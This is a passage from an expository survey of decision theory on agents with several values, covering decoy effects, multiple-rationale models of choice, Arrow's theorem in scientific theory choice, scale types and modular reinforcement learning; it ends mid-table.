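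The most informative of the 38 studies compared two ways of displaying the same gambles. People chose between a 73% chance of winning $197 and a 28% chance of winning $516, and some also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. The decoy doubled the share of people who chose the $516 gamble, from 14% to 28%, when the chances appeared as numbers, but raised it only from 24% to 26% when they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel. Nobody who saw the wheels picked the decoy, so people could apparently tell that it was worse than the $516 gamble. De Clippel and Eliaz's rule uses only the rankings, which were the same in both displays, so it cannot explain the difference.

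A second version of the study also raises doubts about the mechanism. The decoy had the same 28% chance of winning as the riskier gamble but a slightly smaller prize, so the riskier gamble did not beat it on probability, where that gamble was weak. When the gambles were described with numbers, the riskier gamble's share of choices still rose from 21% to 37%.

The best recent evidence on when the attraction effect holds comes from a registered report, a study whose methods a journal reviews before the researchers collect data. In *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 2,293 people make choices about six kinds of goods, including apartments, laptops and paper towels. The effect was robust across conditions, whether people saw numbers or bar graphs. Its strength depended on the format and on the order of the options,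 but not on whether the options were in rows or columns.

This result may differ from the failures because bar graphs show amounts that people can compare directly, while flavours and photographs mostly don't. Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021), in *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, similarly conclude that the effects are most reliable when attributes are concrete. In the studies they review, both effects also grew when people had more time to decide, and the compromise effect reversed when people learned about gambles by sampling them.

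The size of these effects depends on the measure. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers and 29,538 observations, found that they reliably change how often people choose one original option relative to the other, but that attraction and compromise only weakly affect an option's share of all choices. A relative gain is much weaker evidence against stable rankings than a gain in total share, because it can arise when the new option draws people away from the competitor.

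### Whether it is irrational

The argument that these effects are irrational is that adding a third job doesn't change the first two, so if X was no better than Y before Z was added, it is no better afterward. Being swayed by a third option also makes people easy to steer. Huber and colleagues imagine a shop that can't sell its $150 camel hair jacket because a $100 one is beside it. The owner adds a $250 jacket that nobody buys, and sales of the $150 one go up.

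However, the menu sometimes changes what an option is worth. Huber and colleagues mention a woman in a small town who won't buy a hat if the shop has a second one like it, because somebody else might wear the other. Her choices are consistent once the description of each hat includes whether the shop has another like it.

The menu can also give the agent evidence about which option is better. Suppose an agent can't tell which of X and Y is better overall, and thinks of all three jobs as random draws from the same pool. Finding that X is better than Z rules out half of the six possible orders, leaving X-Y-Z, X-Z-Y and Y-X-Z. X is better than Y in two of these three, so the agent should now think X is twice as likely as Y to be the better job. This reasoning fails if someone put Z on the menu because it was worse than X, as shops and experimenters do.

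Emir Kamenica developed a market version of the argument in 2008. A shopper who doesn't know how much quality they need can learn something from the range a company sells, since the company presumably knows what its customers want. Kamenica showed that, under some conditions, rational but uninformed shoppers will display both effects. De Clippel and Eliaz (2009), in an earlier version of *Reason-Based Choice*, object that the model has other equilibria and that people display the effects in experiments where nobody is selling anything.

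Simonson's study also counts against this explanation, at least as a full account. The questionnaire gave the range of each attribute across the whole market, so students didn't have to infer from the menu that calculators had between 6 and 98 functions. They still moved towards the middle of the menu, even when every calculator on it was near the bottom of that range.

The argument from information also requires the agent to be uncertain about something. If it knows everything about X and Y but has no way to weigh pay against leisure, the presence of Z gives it no information about which job is better. It may still use Z to choose between them, which does no harm as long as it wouldn't pay money to switch each time the menu changes.

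## Inferring hidden values from choices: Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler's theorem

De Clippel and Eliaz could recover an agent's two rankings from its choices because they assumed that it had two values and combined them by a known rule. An observer who knows neither the number of values nor the rule has a harder problem. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings it takes to explain a given pattern of choices, and showed that any pattern can be explained with enough rankings.

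### One ranking for each occasion

If an agent that always follows a single ranking picks an option from a menu, it still picks that option when other options are removed. Economists call this consistency condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it is different from Arrow's condition of the same name.

Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both choices, but two rankings do. The diner takes frog's legs as a sign of a skilled cook, and prefers steak from a skilled cook and chicken from anyone else.

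Kalai and colleagues generalised this kind of explanation. In their model, a set of orderings without ties explains an agent's choices if, for every menu, at least one of the orderings ranks the agent's pick above the other options. The agent chooses according to any one of its values on each occasion and never combines them.

### How many orderings are enough

With *N* options, *N* orderings always suffice, because each option can have an ordering that ranks it first. Kalai and colleagues showed that *N* − 1 are enough. To construct them, we fix an option *b* that the agent does not pick from the full menu. Each other option *a* then gets an ordering with *a* first, *b* second and the rest in any order.

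1. If the agent picks an option other than *b* from some menu, the ordering with that option first explains the choice.
2. If the agent picks *b*, the menu can't be the full one, so some option *x* is missing from it. The ordering with *x* first and *b* second explains the choice, since *b* is the best option left.

Two orderings can therefore explain any choices among three jobs. There are 24 possible patterns, and a single ordering explains only six of them.

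The agent that counted majorities among pay, meaning and leisure preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose it takes A when all three jobs are available. With C as *b*, the proof gives the orderings A-C-B and B-C-A. The second is the agent's ranking by meaning, but the first doesn't match any of its values. The rankings by pay and meaning would also explain all its choices, since pay explains every choice except C over A, which meaning explains. Either way, the observer has no reason to suspect that the agent cares about leisure, even though its preferences would not have formed a cycle without it.

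With many options, nearly every pattern of choices needs the full *N* − 1 orderings to explain it. Suppose 18 orderings explain an agent's choices among 20 options. Kalai and colleagues show that one can always give the orderings different top options, which leaves two options, *a* and *b*, that none of them ranks first. Some orderings rank *a* above *b* and the others rank *b* above *a*, so one of these groups contains at most nine orderings. Suppose it is the group that ranks *a* above *b*.

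The agent can't pick *a* from any menu that contains *a*, *b* and the top options of that group, because each ordering in the group prefers its own top option to *a* and every other ordering prefers *b* to *a*. There are at least 512 such menus, and an agent choosing at random would avoid *a* on all of them less than once in 200 billion times. Even allowing for all the ways to select *a*, *b* and the group's top options, fewer than one choice pattern in 600 can be explained by 18 orderings.

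This result is based on counting every conceivable pattern of choices equally, and most of those patterns are erratic, so it doesn't imply that people need 19 values to choose among 20 things. If two orderings explained someone's choices among 20 options, that would be impressive evidence, but confirming it for every menu would take over a million observations.

### Why the smallest number can mislead

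Kalai and colleagues propose looking for the explanation that uses the fewest orderings, and trusting it less the more orderings it uses. For some agents this gives the right answer. One of their examples is an agent that does the most moral thing available unless that would hurt its own interests too much, in which case it does whatever serves it best. Explaining its choices typically takes two orderings, which can be its rankings by morality and by self-interest.

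Suppose instead that the agent chooses the most moral option available if that option is moral enough, and otherwise the option that best serves its own interests. Its choices no longer reveal that it has two values, because a single ordering explains them all. That ordering puts the sufficiently moral options at the top, ranked by morality, and the others below them, ranked by self-interest.

The method can also find the right number of values but the wrong values. Amartya Sen described a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. If the slices are A, B, C and D, from largest to smallest, two orderings are enough to explain all the guest's choices.

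| Ordering | Menus it explains |
|---|---|
| B, A, D, C | AB, CD, ABC, ABD, ABCD |
| C, D, A, B | AC, AD, BC, BD, ACD, BCD |

The guest presumably likes cake and doesn't want to look greedy, but neither ordering resembles either motive. The number of orderings needed also grows with the number of slices, *N*, although the guest's motives stay the same. It is log₂ *N*, rounded up, so eight slices need three orderings and a thousand need ten.

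The method overcounts most when an agent compromises between its values. Kalai and colleagues consider a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right line. De Clippel and Eliaz's agent, who bargains between two rankings, chooses the same way when the rankings are exact opposites. With *N* candidates, explaining these choices takes more than *N* − 6√*N* orderings, so with 10,000 candidates the observer would conclude that an agent with two values had more than 9,400. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that two opposed rationales, balanced against each other in every choice, may explain the median rule better.

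### Eliminating options one value at a time

If any value can decide on any occasion, the observer has too much freedom in inferring values from choices. Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, remove much of this freedom by assuming that the agent applies its values in the same order every time. The agent uses each value in turn to discard every remaining option that is worse, by that value, than another remaining option. A value need not be transitive or rank every pair of options.

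Their example is a commuter who chooses among three routes to work, A, B and C, by considering traffic first and length second. Route B has less traffic than C, but the commuter finds it too hard to compare A's traffic with that of either. From shortest to longest, the routes are C, A, B.

- From A and B, the commuter takes A, which is shorter.
- From B and C, the commuter takes B, which has less traffic.
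- From A and C, the commuter takes C, which is shorter.
- From all three, the commuter takes A, because traffic eliminates C and length then eliminates B.

The model therefore allows cycles, but it can't explain a commuter who takes B over A and B over C, yet takes another route when all three are open. The first value that distinguishes B from A must favour B, and so must the first that distinguishes B from C. No value can then eliminate B, and the values eventually eliminate both A and C. Adding more values doesn't help, because the argument applies to any number of them.

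Luce and Raiffa's diner shows the forbidden pattern if the diner also prefers chicken to frog's legs. The sequential model allows 12 of the 24 possible choice patterns for three options, however many values the agent has, while Kalai and colleagues' model allows all 24 with two values.

Manzini and Mariotti also found an exact test for two values, with two conditions. First, an agent that picks the same option from each of two menus must also pick it from the combined menu. Second, if an agent chooses steak over fish when nothing else is available, and still chooses steak when a long list of pizzas is added, it must not choose fish when only some of those pizzas are added.

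Passing the test doesn't fully reveal the values. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (Akgün and Gerasimou, 2026) lists 12 pairs of values that would produce the commuter's choices. In all 12, the first value ranks B above C and the second ranks C above A, but the pairs differ on the rest, including which value ranks A above B. If each value's preferences must be transitive, only the pair in the example remains.

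### When the observer knows the rule

Even if an observer knows how an agent combines its values, the agent's choices may not reveal what those values are. Suppose the observer knows that the agent chooses by majority vote among its values, and sees its choice from every pair of four jobs, A, B, C and D. To explain why it prefers A to B, the observer can suppose that it has one value that ranks the jobs A, B, C, D and another that ranks them D, C, A, B. Both put A above B, and they disagree about every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel out. Two such values for each of the six pairs can explain any set of pairwise choices. David McGarvey published this construction in 1953.

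Pairwise choices can refute the hypothesis that an agent counts majorities among its values only if the hypothesis limits the number of values enough. A single cycle would refute it for two values, because majority counting needs at least three to produce a cycle, but no set of pairwise choices could refute it for 12.

Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that the problem is general. In their models each self has a utility function, and the agent combines these functions by a rule that can depend on the menu. They measure irrationality by the number of times an agent's choices violate the menu version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The number of violations that a rule can always explain grows in proportion to the number of selves. Even a fully specified rule therefore typically has no testable implications unless something limits the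 number of selves.

The working paper *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008) shows that, under a further assumption called scale invariance and setting aside exceptional cases, an agent needs at most five utility functions ("reasons") for each violation ("mistake"). An agent with three violations would therefore need no more than about 15 utility functions, and a particular agent may need far fewer. But someone who can add five utility functions for each surprising choice can never be proved wrong, so their account doesn't explain much.

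The sequential model and de Clippel and Eliaz's bargaining rule are exceptions, because both rule out some behaviour no matter how many values the agent has.

The rule that combines the agent's values can also be impossible to infer. Alcantud, Cantone and colleagues (2022), in *Rationalization of indecisive choice behavior by majoritarian ballots*, consider an agent whose values can each endorse several options on a menu, or none. The agent accepts an option if more than a certain share of its values endorse it. They proved that every threshold allows exactly the same patterns of acceptance, those in which an accepted option is still accepted when other options are removed from the menu. An observer therefore can't tell from the choices alone whether an agent requires a majority or only a single endorsement.

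### Finding the fewest values

Finding the smallest set of values that explains an agent's choices can be a hard computational problem. If an agent picks X from a menu containing Y, and Y from a menu containing X, no single ordering explains both choices. Sorting the menus into the fewest compatible groups resembles scheduling exams in the fewest time slots when some students take several subjects.

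Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior*, proved that the problem is NP-complete if the observer has seen choices from only some menus. Nobody knows a method for NP-complete problems that stays practical as they grow, and most researchers doubt that one exists. If the observer has seen choices from every menu, the problem is easier relative to the amount of data, but 15 options form more than 32,000 menus.

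*The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior* (Demuynck, 2010) shows that even checking whether two orderings are enough to explain an agent's choices is NP-complete. Testing the sequential model is easy with two values and NP-complete with three or more.

Demuynck also measured how much each model rules out. He simulated agents that picked at random from six menus, where each of six options had an 80% chance of appearing on each menu. The table gives the share of these agents whose choices each model could not explain.

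| Number of values | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any value can decide | 99.8% | 77% | 16% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Values eliminate in a fixed order | 99.8% | 91% | 80% | 78% | 78% |

Kalai and colleagues' model restricts choices substantially with two values but rules out almost nothing with four. The sequential model keeps most of its restrictive power. Both models need large menus to rule much out. When each option had only a 20% chance of appearing, even a single ordering explained more than half of the random agents.

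For small sets of options, computing time is not the main obstacle. Akgün and Gerasimou needed a few hours on a laptop to fit several models to two experiments that Manzini ran with members of a knitting website. In one, 277 people chose among four dresses, and in the other, 336 chose among five ponchos. A single ordering explained all of a person's choices for 70% of the first group and 50% of the second.

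Sequential elimination by two values explained only 5% of the remaining people with the dresses and 10% with the ponchos. A rival model, in which the agent has one ordering but overlooks some options, explained 91% and 100%. With the ponchos, however, the rival model also explained all 10,000 simulated agents that chose at random, so its perfect score is no evidence that people overlook options. Sequential elimination explained about 1% of the random agents with the dresses and 0.3% with the ponchos, which makes its few successes more convincing. Most people whose choices did not fit a single ordering were only one or two choices away from fitting one, so many of them may have one ordering and make occasional slips.

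### Identifying the values independently

An explanation with many values can still have content if the observer identifies the values without using the choices they are meant to explain. May did this in his experiment by fixing the partners' attributes before anyone chose, so cycles in the wrong direction would have counted against majority counting. Anyone who learns that Sen's guest worries about looking greedy also has a better explanation than the two strange orderings of cake. Kalai and colleagues agree that such information should take precedence and recommend their own method mainly for cases where the observer has none.

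Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, apply to AI systems a cognitive model of polite speech in which a speaker chooses what to say by weighting competing utility functions. The model names and defines these functions in advance, so the observer only has to estimate their weights. During post-training, the weights shifted most in the early stages, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had a more persistent effect than the feedback dataset or the alignment method. If the model leaves out something the speaker cares about, the observer will attribute its influence to the values that are included.

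## Comparing gains across values: Kuhn's scientist choosing a theory

Most of the rules so far use only rankings, and Arrow required a rule to handle every possible combination of them. A rule can use more than rankings if the agent knows how much better one option is than another, and it can leave out combinations of rankings that could never arise. Philosophers have debated both possibilities mainly in connection with science, where researchers must choose between theories that are good in different ways.

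### Too many rules, or none

The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn listed five criteria by which scientists judge theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He held that there is "no neutral algorithm" for combining them, and in a 1977 essay he gave two reasons. First, the criteria are ambiguous. Whether Copernicus's astronomy was simpler than Ptolemy's depends on what simplicity means, because it used less mathematical apparatus but took just as much calculation to predict a planet's position. Second, scientists who agree about how well each theory does on each criterion can still weight the criteria differently.

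Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, treats the second problem, weighing the values against each other, as the basic one. A scientist can remove the ambiguity by counting economical mathematics and ease of calculation as separate values, but then has one more value to weigh.

Kuhn thought that many rules were acceptable and that two reasonable scientists could use different ones, but he did not conclude that science is irrational. Okasha argued that the problem may be worse, because Arrow's theorem threatens to show that no rule is acceptable. Each criterion ranks the theories, so it can take the place of a voter, and Arrow's conditions look reasonable here too. For example, a theory that is better on all five criteria is surely better overall. If Kuhn is right, philosophers can look for further conditions to narrow down the rules, or accept that rational scientists may disagree,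 but neither response helps if no rule is acceptable.

One reply is that Arrow's theorem requires at least three options, and Kuhn's own examples involve only two theories, such as oxygen and phlogiston. But scientists often choose among more than two. A researcher who finds a correlation between X and Y has at least three explanations to consider: X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both.

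Another reply is to let accuracy dictate and use simplicity only to break ties. But data contain errors, and a complicated curve that passes through every data point fits those errors too, so it tends to predict new data badly. Morreau (2013) points out in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* that a scientist who cares most about long-run accuracy therefore has to balance fit against simplicity.

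### What the scores mean

Okasha's own solution uses a framework that Amartya Sen developed in the 1970s. Each option now gets a score on each value, and the rule turns these scores into an overall ranking. Arrow's conditions carry over, except that independence now requires the overall ranking of two options to depend only on their scores. Sen's framework also requires the rule to produce the same ranking from any two sets of scores that contain the same information.

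Suppose a scientist scores three theories on two values.

| Theory | Accuracy | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 8 |

Which rules are available depends on what these numbers mean.

| Meaningful information | Changes that make no difference | Example of a rule without a dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Order within each value | Any that preserve each value's order | None |
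| Size of gaps within each value | A new unit and zero for either value | None |
| Levels across values | Any order-preserving change applied to both values alike | Worst score first: B, A, C |
| Gains across values | A new unit for both values together, a new zero for either | Sum: A, B, C |
| Percentage changes in each value | A new unit for either value, with zero fixed | Product: B, A, C |

The first row is Arrow's own case. In the second, the scientist can also say that A's lead over B in accuracy is as large as B's lead over C, but this doesn't help. Each value has an arbitrary unit and zero, as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do, so accuracy scores of 9 and 5 contain the same information as 1,000 and 0, or as 5.1 and 5. Two scores therefore show only which theory is more accurate. To call the gap large, the scientist would need to compare it with a gap involving a third theory, which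 independence rules out.

If levels are comparable, the scientist can say that theory A is more accurate than it is simple. The scientist can then rank the theories by their worst scores, which are 2, 5 and 1 for A, B and C, and use the other score to break ties. This resembles John Rawls's principle of judging a society by its worst-off members. Squaring all six scores changes the worst ones to 4, 25 and 1, which leaves the ranking the same. But squaring can change a ranking based on sums. The original scores add up to 11, 10 and 9, while their squares add up to 85, 50 and 65, which moves C from last place to second.

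Sums require comparable gains instead. Moving from B to A gains four points of accuracy and loses three of simplicity, so if a point counts equally on both values, A is better. Adding 100 to every simplicity score wouldn't affect this ranking, though it would ruin the worst-score rule, because accuracy would always be the lower score and would decide everything. (The economist John Harsanyi gave a separate argument for weighted sums, based on preferences between gambles.)

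But the sum depends on the unit used for each value. Suppose a colleague records simplicity on a scale with twice as many points, so that the scores become 4, 10 and 16. The sums are now 13, 15 and 17. The ranking is C, B, A, the reverse of the original, even though the theories haven't changed. To keep the original ranking, the scientist must count each new simplicity point as half a point of accuracy. A learning agent that adds up scores from separate goals can go wrong in the same way if the scales don't match.

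Multiplying the scores avoids this problem. The products are 18, 25 and 8, and doubling every simplicity score doubles all three, so the ranking stays the same. Multiplication compares percentage changes, and moving from A to B lowers accuracy by 44% but raises simplicity by 150%. Each value must have a natural zero, as length does. Kai-yuen Tsui and John Weymark proved in 1997 that this much information is enough to avoid Arrow's result, provided that no score is negative.

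### Exchange rates in science

Okasha's main example of the escape is Bayesian reasoning, which ranks theories by multiplying two probabilities. The first is the theory's prior probability, or how plausible it was before the evidence came in. The second is its likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the theory is true. Suppose one theory has a prior of 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.1, and a rival has 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.06 and 0.10, so the rival wins. If the first theory's likelihood were 0.4, its product would be 0.24 and it would win, even though it would still have the higher prior and the lower likelihood. The rule uses more than these two rankings, so Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to it.

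His other example is choosing between statistical models. The Akaike Information Criterion scores a model by taking the logarithm of the probability it gives the data at its best fit, then subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. An extra parameter is therefore worth adding only if it raises the logarithm by more than one. Under certain assumptions, the score estimates how well the model will predict new data, so this exchange rate isn't a matter of taste.

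In both examples, though, the exchange rate exists because the two values serve a further goal, such as finding the most probable theory or predicting well, so the values are not really fragmented. An agent torn between pay and meaning may have no such goal.

The philosopher Jacob Stegenga objected that scientists usually have only rankings, which they can't compare across criteria. In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality* (2015), Okasha largely agrees, and claims only that the escape works in some cases. Even in those cases, Kuhn's problem returns, because many rules satisfy Arrow's conditions once scores are comparable, and a scientist needs some further reason to prefer one of them.

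Gaertner and Wüthrich (2016), in *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, propose grading theories in the same words on every criterion. This makes the criteria comparable, but somebody still has to decide that "good" simplicity is as valuable as "good" accuracy. Later work on this approach includes Boyer Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026).

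### Rankings that could not have been different

Morreau thinks the threat never arises, because Arrow's theorem requires a rule that covers every possible profile and scientists don't need one. Different data could reverse which of two theories is more accurate, but not which is simpler. If one statistical model has fewer adjustable parameters than another, no observation could change that. A scientist therefore doesn't need a rule that covers profiles in which the simplicity ranking is different.

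This rules out many profiles. Seven theories can be ranked in 47,293 ways, counting ties, so two criteria can produce more than 2.2 billion profiles. In Morreau's toy model of science, theories and data are both sets of possible states of the world. With seven theories and 511 possible bodies of data, at most 511 profiles can occur, all with the same simplicity ranking.

Okasha accepted the point about simplicity but replied that it doesn't settle the matter. Arrow's proof doesn't need every profile, and economists have found many smaller sets of profiles that still produce a dictator. Nobody in the debate had shown whether fixing one value's ranking was enough to avoid a dictator.

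Some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions when simplicity's ranking is fixed, but they have an unattractive feature. Suppose the theories, from simplest to least simple, are always A, B, C. The scientist could always put C last and let accuracy decide between A and B. This rule always produces an ordering and satisfies independence. It can't violate the Pareto principle, because the two values never agree that C is better than A or B. Neither value is a dictator, since accuracy decides one pair and simplicity the other two. But the scientist has rejected C before seeing any data, and would still reject it if it fit the data perfectly and A and B hardly fit at all.

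Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, proved that every rule of this kind has a similar defect. For any three options, either the fixed value settles at least one pair in advance, or some other value settles all three pairs by itself. So Morreau was right that a fixed ranking can remove the impossibility, but a scientist still can't balance simplicity against accuracy on every pair using rankings alone.

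### When every ranking is fixed

Susan Hurley's objection, that a moral criterion can rank a given set of options in only one way, goes further than Morreau's. If this holds for all of an agent's values, there is only one profile, so Arrow's independence condition, which compares profiles, rules nothing out. Theorists have answered with single-profile versions of the theorem. These replace independence with neutrality, the requirement that if the values rank one pair of options exactly as they rank another, the overall preference must also rank both pairs the same way. These versions also assume that the options are varied enough.

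With two values and no ties, the argument is short. Suppose the rankings are as follows.

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | B | A | C |
| Simplicity | A | C | B |

Accuracy favours B over both A and C, while simplicity favours both A and C over B. By neutrality, the scientist must resolve these two conflicts in the same way. If either value wins one conflict, it wins them all and is a dictator. If the conflicts are ties instead, B is as good as A and as good as C, so A and C must be equally good. This violates the Pareto principle, because A is better than C on both values. One value must therefore be a dictator, even with only three theories and one profile.

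Whether this is a problem depends on neutrality. Morreau suggests that simplicity might matter more in physics than in ecology, so two conflicts that look the same could deserve different verdicts. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that such a difference needs an explanation, which will probably reveal a more fundamental value that applies in both fields. They reply similarly to Hurley, who described a moral theory that maximises total welfare unless someone would fall below a minimum, in which case equality matters more. They suggest that the number of people below the minimum may be another value.

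These replies are plausible when neutrality concerns scores. When it concerns only rankings, as in the proof above, a simpler objection is that it requires the scientist to treat a huge gain in accuracy with a tiny loss in simplicity the same as a tiny gain with a huge loss. Anyone who can tell these cases apart should reject neutrality. But telling them apart requires some way of comparing gains across values, so fixing the profile doesn't remove the need for that information.

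### Options along a line

Morreau's restriction fixes one value's ranking, while single-peakedness lets every ranking vary but limits its shape. The options must lie along one line, and each value must rank them lower the further they are in either direction from its top option. Majority counting then can't produce cycles, as noted in connection with May's students.

One agent's values most naturally have this pattern when they all depend on a single quantity. Suppose a scientist is choosing how many parameters to give a model, from one to five. The model is simplest with one parameter and fits the existing data best with five. Its accuracy on data held back for testing is highest with three and falls off on either side. Three parameters beat one or two by a majority, because three is better for both fit and test accuracy, and they beat four or five because three is better for both simplicity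 and test accuracy. When an odd number of values have this pattern, the middle one of their top-ranked options always beats every other option by a majority, and the full majority ranking is an ordering.

For any three options on such a line, no value ranks the middle one last. Each of the three jobs in the first section came last on one value, so no arrangement could make the rankings single-peaked. This is not surprising, since pay, meaning and leisure don't all depend on one feature of a job.

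Engineers have had a similar dispute, which Gaertner recounts. Michael Scott and Erik Antonsson argued in 1999 that Arrow's theorem doesn't threaten an engineer who compares designs on several criteria. They observed that nearly every requirement has one of three forms: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Preferences of each form have a single peak. Maarten Franssen disagreed in 2005. He held that choosing a design by several criteria has the same structure as choosing by vote, and that engineers should study the methods social choice theorists have developed, such as majority rule and Kemeny's rule.

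Scott and Antonsson's observation is correct for each requirement on its own scale, but single-peakedness requires arranging the designs on one line that works for every requirement. If Gaertner's four designs are arranged by power, from a to d, the rankings by weight and by power-to-weight ratio are single-peaked. The ranking by cost isn't, because d is cheapest and a is next, ahead of b and c. Less is better for cost, as it is for weight, but cost doesn't rise steadily with power.

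Scott and Antonsson also pointed out that designs must meet fixed limits, such as a maximum stress or a government regulation. Limits reduce the number of options, but they don't necessarily remove a cycle. If a regulation excluded design c, for example, the remaining three would still form a majority cycle. Franssen's argument therefore seems stronger, although majority counting won't produce a cycle for an engineer whose criteria do share one line.

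### Values on different types of scale

Sen's levels assume that all the values have the same kind of score. This assumption is natural for a group of people, but less so for one agent's values. Hedden and Nebel give the example of a person's welfare. Pleasure might have a natural zero, so that one experience could be twice as pleasant as another. The satisfaction of preferences might have meaningful differences but no natural zero, and the contemplation of beauty might only allow ranking.

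The agent could throw away the extra information about pleasure and treat all three values as rankings, but that is wasteful and brings back Arrow's problem. It could instead invent numbers for beauty, such as Borda scores, but the numbers would be arbitrary.

A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that no better method exists. Suppose the values fall into two or more groups, with no comparisons between groups. Suppose also that the rule satisfies the Pareto principle and independence, treats options with identical scores as equally good, and never reverses a strict preference because of very small changes in the scores. If rescaling any group's scores must also leave the ranking unchanged, one group completely determines the overall preference, and the others can't even break ties. Multiplying the scores doesn't avoid this result, because scores can be negative.

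Hedden and Nebel blame the rescaling requirement because it conflates two things. Suppose an agent compares jobs by daily pay and commuting time, and counts each hour of commuting as a loss of $30.

| Job | Pay | Commute | Pay minus commuting cost | The same if commutes double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | 2 hours | $140 | $80 |
| B | $160 | 1 hour | $130 | $100 |

The agent prefers A. If it starts to record commutes in half-hours, the numbers double, but the cost per unit halves to $15, so it still prefers A. If roadworks double the commutes, the numbers also double, but now the agent has a good reason to prefer B. A framework that contains only numbers can't distinguish the two cases, so it requires the same ranking in both. Hedden and Nebel replace the numbers with the amounts they stand for, such as two hours, which removes the justification for requiring the same ranking.

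This also explains the reversal in the scientist's sums. The colleague who doubled the simplicity scores changed the unit but not the exchange rate. The sum was wrong only because the scientist kept giving each new point the same weight as an old one.

This is a convincing answer to the theorem, but it doesn't supply an exchange rate, so it gives no reason to choose $30 an hour over $20. For a value such as beauty, whose levels can only be ranked, the agent would have to assign a number to each level directly. Hedden and Nebel offer such a rule only to show that the other conditions are compatible, and they expect the right method to differ from one subject to another.

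### Whether people have a common scale

The psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown think that people often have no exchange rate between their values. In *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), they argue that people compare options only with respect to a specific value that matters at the time, not on a universal scale such as utility or happiness.

Walasek and Brown's main example is a university department hiring a lecturer. One candidate has a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has 40 and 7. Walasek and Brown hold that no fact settles whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in citations outweighs the second's three-point lead in teaching. The department can still make trade-offs within a value. If outgoing and conscientious people both tend to teach well, it can work out how much of one trait makes up for a lack of the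 other. When teaching and research conflict, however, it has to choose on one value alone or count the values on which each candidate is better.

Walasek and Brown can't prove directly that a universal scale doesn't exist, so they look for behaviour that would be puzzling if it did. People set very inconsistent punitive damages for crimes unless someone gives them a scale. How much people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. Measures of well-being separate into at least three components, and income predicts some of these but not others. Walasek and Brown also suggest that attraction and compromise effects arise because the available options change which value a person has in mind.

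These findings fit their view, but most are also consistent with people having a common scale and applying it inaccurately. Someone who values each dollar less when they have more money will pay more to avoid the same pain when they are richer, unless the sums are too small to affect how much they value a dollar. A person can also have one overall aim that depends on several components of well-being. The evidence that people's exchange rates are unstable is stronger than the evidence that they have none.

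Brain research is often cited as evidence for a common scale, because some of the same regions respond to money, food and attractive faces. Walasek and Brown answer that this activity doesn't require one. A person who decides only by the attribute that varies most between the options would often make the choices that a utility model predicts, and so could produce similar correlations.

However, they go too far in saying that relying on ranks makes intransitive preferences and reversals inevitable, because lexical priority relies only on ranks and avoids both.

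The psychologist Jonathan Baron has objected that some choices between very different values are easy. For example, a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection would accept a treatment that raised her risk of miscarriage by one in 100,000. Walasek and Brown reply that she may be following a simple rule rather than weighing the values. One choice can't show which explanation is right, but further choices could. If she would refuse the treatment at a risk of one in two, she isn't giving her own health absolute priority, though she might still be ignoring risks below some fixed threshold. If the highest risk she would accept rises steadily with the danger of the infection, she isn't using a fixed threshold and is probably weighing one value against the other.

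## Adding up scores from separate goals: modular reinforcement learning

Modular reinforcement learning splits an agent into modules, each of which learns from its own reward to pursue one goal. An arbitrator combines the modules' scores to choose one action at each step. The modules correspond to values and the actions to options. A scientist who adds scores for accuracy and simplicity can notice when a colleague changes the units, but a program that adds up scores it has learned for separate goals has no such check.

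### How modules learn, and how their scores add up

Suppose a simulated rabbit lives on a grid of 25 squares and must find food while avoiding a wolf. The rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any square, so there are 25³, or 15,625, situations to learn about. A food module can ignore the wolf, and a wolf module can ignore the food, so each has only 25², or 625, situations to learn about.

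A module learns a score for every action in every situation. The score estimates the module's total future reward if the agent takes that action, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor *γ* (here 0.9) once for every step of delay. After each step, the module moves its score for the action just taken towards the reward it received plus *γ* times a score for the next action.

The simplest arbitrator adds up the modules' scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, and Sprague and Ballard (2003), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, proposed equivalent versions of this rule:

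*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*₁(*s*, *a*) + … + *Q*ₙ(*s*, *a*)

Here *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is module *i*'s score for action *a* in situation *s*. Because the arbitrator has all the scores, it can pick a compromise that is second-best for every module. It would miss that compromise if it received only each module's highest-scoring action.

A module's scores also depend on what the agent will do next. Q-learning, a common learning method, can get this wrong because it scores each action as if the agent will always take that module's favourite actions afterwards. Suppose the rabbit stands between a carrot and a pool of water and can have only one of them, but can also wait.

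| Action | Carrot module | Water module | Sum |
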